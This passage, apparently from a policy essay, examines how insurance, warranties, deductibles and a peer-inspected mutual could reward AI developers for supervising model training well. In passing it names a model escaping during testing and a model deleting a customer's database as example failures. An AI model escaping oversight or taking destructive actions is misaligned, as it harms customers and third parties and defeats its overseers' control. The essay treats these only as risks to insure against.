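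The technology for full tamper-evident logging is not ready either. They place such logging at their highest level, which they thought in January 2026 might be feasible by late 2027. Until then, an insurer could require simple measures such as keeping training logs for several years. Missing logs would be easy to spot, though this would not prove that the developer had left the remaining logs unaltered.

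### Warranties

A warranty would let an insurer or customer reward good supervision without having to inspect it. Suppose a developer promises to pay its customers $100 million if its model causes a specified kind of disaster. On average, the promise costs the developer $1 million a year if good supervision keeps the yearly risk at 1%, and $2 million if poor supervision leaves it at 2%. A developer that improves its supervision saves the full $1 million difference, whereas the imperfect audit would save it about $390,000 on the same amount of cover. A developer that knows its supervision is good can also offer a larger warranty than its rivals at the same cost.

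A high deductible works in much the same way. The benefit disappears if the developer buys other insurance to cover the promise or the deductible, because the new insurer would again have to work out how good the supervision is.

The developer also has to believe the 1% and 2% figures. A confident developer may think its risk is tiny however it supervises training, and it could offer the warranty for decades without finding out it was wrong. The contract must also define failure in a way that a court can recognise. "The model deleted the customer's database" would work, but "the model gave subtly worse advice than it could have" would lead to repeated disputes. And a warranty to customers doesn't cover people who never signed a contract, such as the victims of a model that escapes during testing.

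Warranties are least useful for the largest losses, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. For smaller losses, a developer like OpenAI that wanted to prove the quality of its training could start by raising the liability cap in its standard customer terms.

### A mutual with peer inspection

Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual like the one nuclear operators have. Suppose ten members each have $10 billion of cover and share all losses equally. If poor supervision raises one member's annual chance of a full $10 billion loss by one percentage point, it adds $100 million a year to expected losses. The other nine members bear $90 million of this, which gives them good reason to find the problem.

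A commercial insurer that carried the whole $10 billion would have as much at stake as the mutual. The mutual's advantage is that its members know how to train models, so their inspectors could recognise a careless scoring system that an ordinary underwriter would miss. If the mutual were the only insurer allowed, a member that disliked the inspectors' findings could not move to a more lenient rival.

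Equal shares would price supervision poorly, however, because a member that removed the extra risk would save only $10 million of the $100 million. The mutual would have to adjust contributions to inspection results, and inspectors make mistakes too. If they were as accurate as the auditors who pass 90% of good supervisors and 30% of poor ones, improving supervision would lower a member's contribution by about $39 million on average. The mutual would also face the same shortage of claims as any other insurer, since pooling all ten developers still gives only ten policy-years a year.

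The members would be inspecting their competitors. They could limit the risk to trade secrets by having the mutual employ its own inspectors and tell members only one another's grades. Preventing members from grading each other leniently would be harder. All ten would save money if the mutual treated thin supervision as normal, and each might hesitate to criticise a practice it also followed. Reinsurers or a regulator could press for stricter grading, though they would depend on the mutual's inspectors for much of their information.

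The mutual would not have to rely on price alone. Its inspectors could find a fault like the leaked reasoning and give the developer 30 days to fix it, without first working out how much the fault should add to the premium. A developer that refused would lose its cover, but this would be a deterrent only if the law required it to be insured to operate.
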